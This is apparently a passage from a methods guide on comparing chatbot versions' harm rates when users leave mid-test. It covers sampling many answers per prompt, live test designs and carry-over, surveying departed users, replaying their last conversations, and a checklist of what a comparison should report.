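The number of answers per prompt also matters, because it can change which model looks safer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Llama looked safer than Qwen until about 1,000 answers per request, when the order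 reversed.

When estimating an average harm rate, generating one answer to each of many conversations usually uses computing power better than generating many answers to a few. Repeated answers become worthwhile when conversations are scarce, as the last conversations of departed users are. Angell and colleagues steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers and then reweight the results, which requires 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition.

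### Live tests that departures disturb less

Replays and prompt sets can't show how people react to a version, so a company will still want a live test. The simplest way to prevent bias from users leaving is to compare only the first answer each user receives after random assignment. A version can't drive users away before they see its first answer, so the users in the two arms differ only by chance. Comparing whole first conversations weakens this protection slightly, because a version can make someone quit halfway through.

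This design misses harms that build up slowly, such as the boundary violations that took scripted patients an average of nine turns to elicit. It also needs many users, because each contributes only one answer. Detecting the difference in the earlier example, 10 against 15 harms per 100,000 answers, would take about 784,000 users in each arm. A company can report harm rates separately for the first answer, the first conversation and the first week. If the versions' rates match at first but differ later, the cause may be delayed harm or selective departure. Replaying the later conversations could help distinguish these two causes.

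Another design randomly assigns a version to each new conversation, so the same person uses both. If someone leaves because of version B, their future conversations disappear from both arms, so the mix of users stays similar. The company should keep the same version throughout a conversation and count harms per conversation started, because a user can still abandon a conversation early.

The drawback is carry-over, where using one version affects later conversations with the other. A user upset by version B may still be distressed when talking to version A, and a memory feature may carry B's bad advice into A's answers. Suppose version A gives a harmful answer in 1% of conversations and version B in 2%, and that having just used B raises the risk in the next conversation by 0.5 percentage points, whichever version answers.

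| Share of conversations with a harmful answer | Version A | Version B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user has only one version | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.5 points |
| Random version for each conversation | 1.25% | 2.25% | 1.0 point |

Half of all conversations in the mixed test follow one with B, so some of the harm that B causes gets counted against A. The design suits harms that a single answer can cause, such as a wrong dose of medicine, but it is a poor choice for emotional reliance, which develops over weeks with the same chatbot.

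The same test can still show whether a version drives people away. If version B handled half of all conversations but 60% of users' last ones, users were more likely to leave after a conversation with B than after one with the other version. This check detects departures right after a bad conversation, but not those that happen only after several bad conversations.

Whichever design it uses, a company should label outputs on its own server, because users who leave often don't report harms. Labeling everything can be expensive. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers for signs of misalignment, and reports that this takes significant computing power. A company can instead label every user's last conversation and a random tenth of the others, then count each conversation in that tenth ten times. This sample still represents all traffic, and it includes all the conversations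 most likely to explain a departure.

### Ask a random sample of the people who left

Server labels can't show why someone left or whether they acted on a dangerous answer. The company can ask users, and it will usually learn more by following up persistently with a small random sample than by emailing everyone once.

Suppose 4,000 of version B's users leave. In both plans below, 10% of those who reply describe a harm that the company had not recorded.

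| Plan | Replies | Possible share of all leavers harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Email all 4,000 once | 800 (20%) | 2% to 82% |
| Pursue a random 400 by email, phone and a small payment | 300 (75%) | 7.5% to 32.5% |

The lower limit assumes that none of the people who didn't reply had been harmed, and the upper limit assumes that all of them had. The smaller survey has a sampling error of up to about five points at either end, but its range is still far narrower. The company needs to sample leavers from both arms, ask them the same questions and put the same effort into getting replies, or a difference in replies could look like a difference in harm.

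The answers can also improve the earlier corrections. They show what share of unexplained departures had an outside cause, so the company doesn't have to guess that share when it sorts departures or calculates a tipping point. They may also reveal a cause of both harm and leaving, such as a bereavement, that wasn't in any log.

Surveying users who left can't recover outputs that the model never produced. Someone who quit in week 2 can describe the reply that made them leave, but not what version B would have told them in week 6. A company that wants to know the risk if nobody had left has to estimate the harm that later replies would have caused them.

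### A proposal: replay the last conversations of people who left

Replaying conversations could supply some of the missing evidence. The company would take the last few conversations of users who left either arm, regenerate the next answers with both versions, and do the same for similar users who stayed. No company appears to have published a test of this.

Replaying the opening requests of leavers and stayers through both versions would show whether the versions differ on the kind of request that leavers were making. It would also show how much riskier those requests were than the stayers' requests when the same version answers both. The logs alone cannot show either. If version B gives harmful answers to 4% of its leavers' opening requests and 1% of the stayers', it is reasonable to start by assuming that departed users' harm rate is about 4 times that of stayers. Without a replay, the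 company would have to derive that multiplier from risk scores or choose it by judgement.

Using only the last conversation, however, can bias the comparison. If people leave version B after bad answers, their last conversations are ones that B handles badly, so replaying only those would make B look worse than A even if the two were equally harmful overall. Replaying the last conversations of people who left version A as well provides a check, but the biases cancel only if the two versions drive people away in similar ways. It is safer to replay the leavers' conversations from before the test, when everyone had version A, because B's answers could not have influenced what people wrote in them.

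Because leavers' conversations are scarce, the company could generate a hundred answers to each. It should still calculate error bars with the user as the unit, since it would learn little about what other people would ask from a hundred answers to one person's question. Conversations may be erased when people delete their accounts, and the company should not keep them for this purpose without consent. Even a complete replay would cover only what leavers had already asked, so the company would still need to vary the multiplier to allow for what they might have asked later.

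### What a version comparison should report

A reader needs at least the following to judge whether departures could explain a difference in harm rates:

1. **Versions and assignment:** the exact releases, the dates, whether the company assigned users, conversations or organisations, and how often another model answered instead.
2. **Estimand:** the formula for the difference, the time horizon, and how departures count.
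3. **Harm measurement:** the definition of a harm, who or what labelled it, and the error rates for each version, including on last conversations.
4. **Counts by week and arm:** users assigned, still active, harmed, departed, banned and censored.
5. **Departure rule:** how long a silence counts as leaving, and the results with a shorter and a longer cut-off.
6. **Harm and departure together:** the hazard and cumulative incidence of each, with confidence intervals that allow for repeated harms to the same user.
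7. **Reasons for leaving:** the share of departures with a known cause in each arm, how the company found it, and the response rate of any survey.
8. **Corrections:** the records behind any weights, the largest weights, the results with and without caps, and the likely shared causes of harm and leaving that nobody measured.
9. **Breaking point:** how much riskier than the remaining users each version's departed users would have to be to reverse the conclusion.
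10. **Missing traffic:** which users and conversations the company excluded, and their share of each arm.
11. **Replay results, if any:** whose conversations the company used and from which dates, the environment error, and how earlier forecasts compared with live rates.
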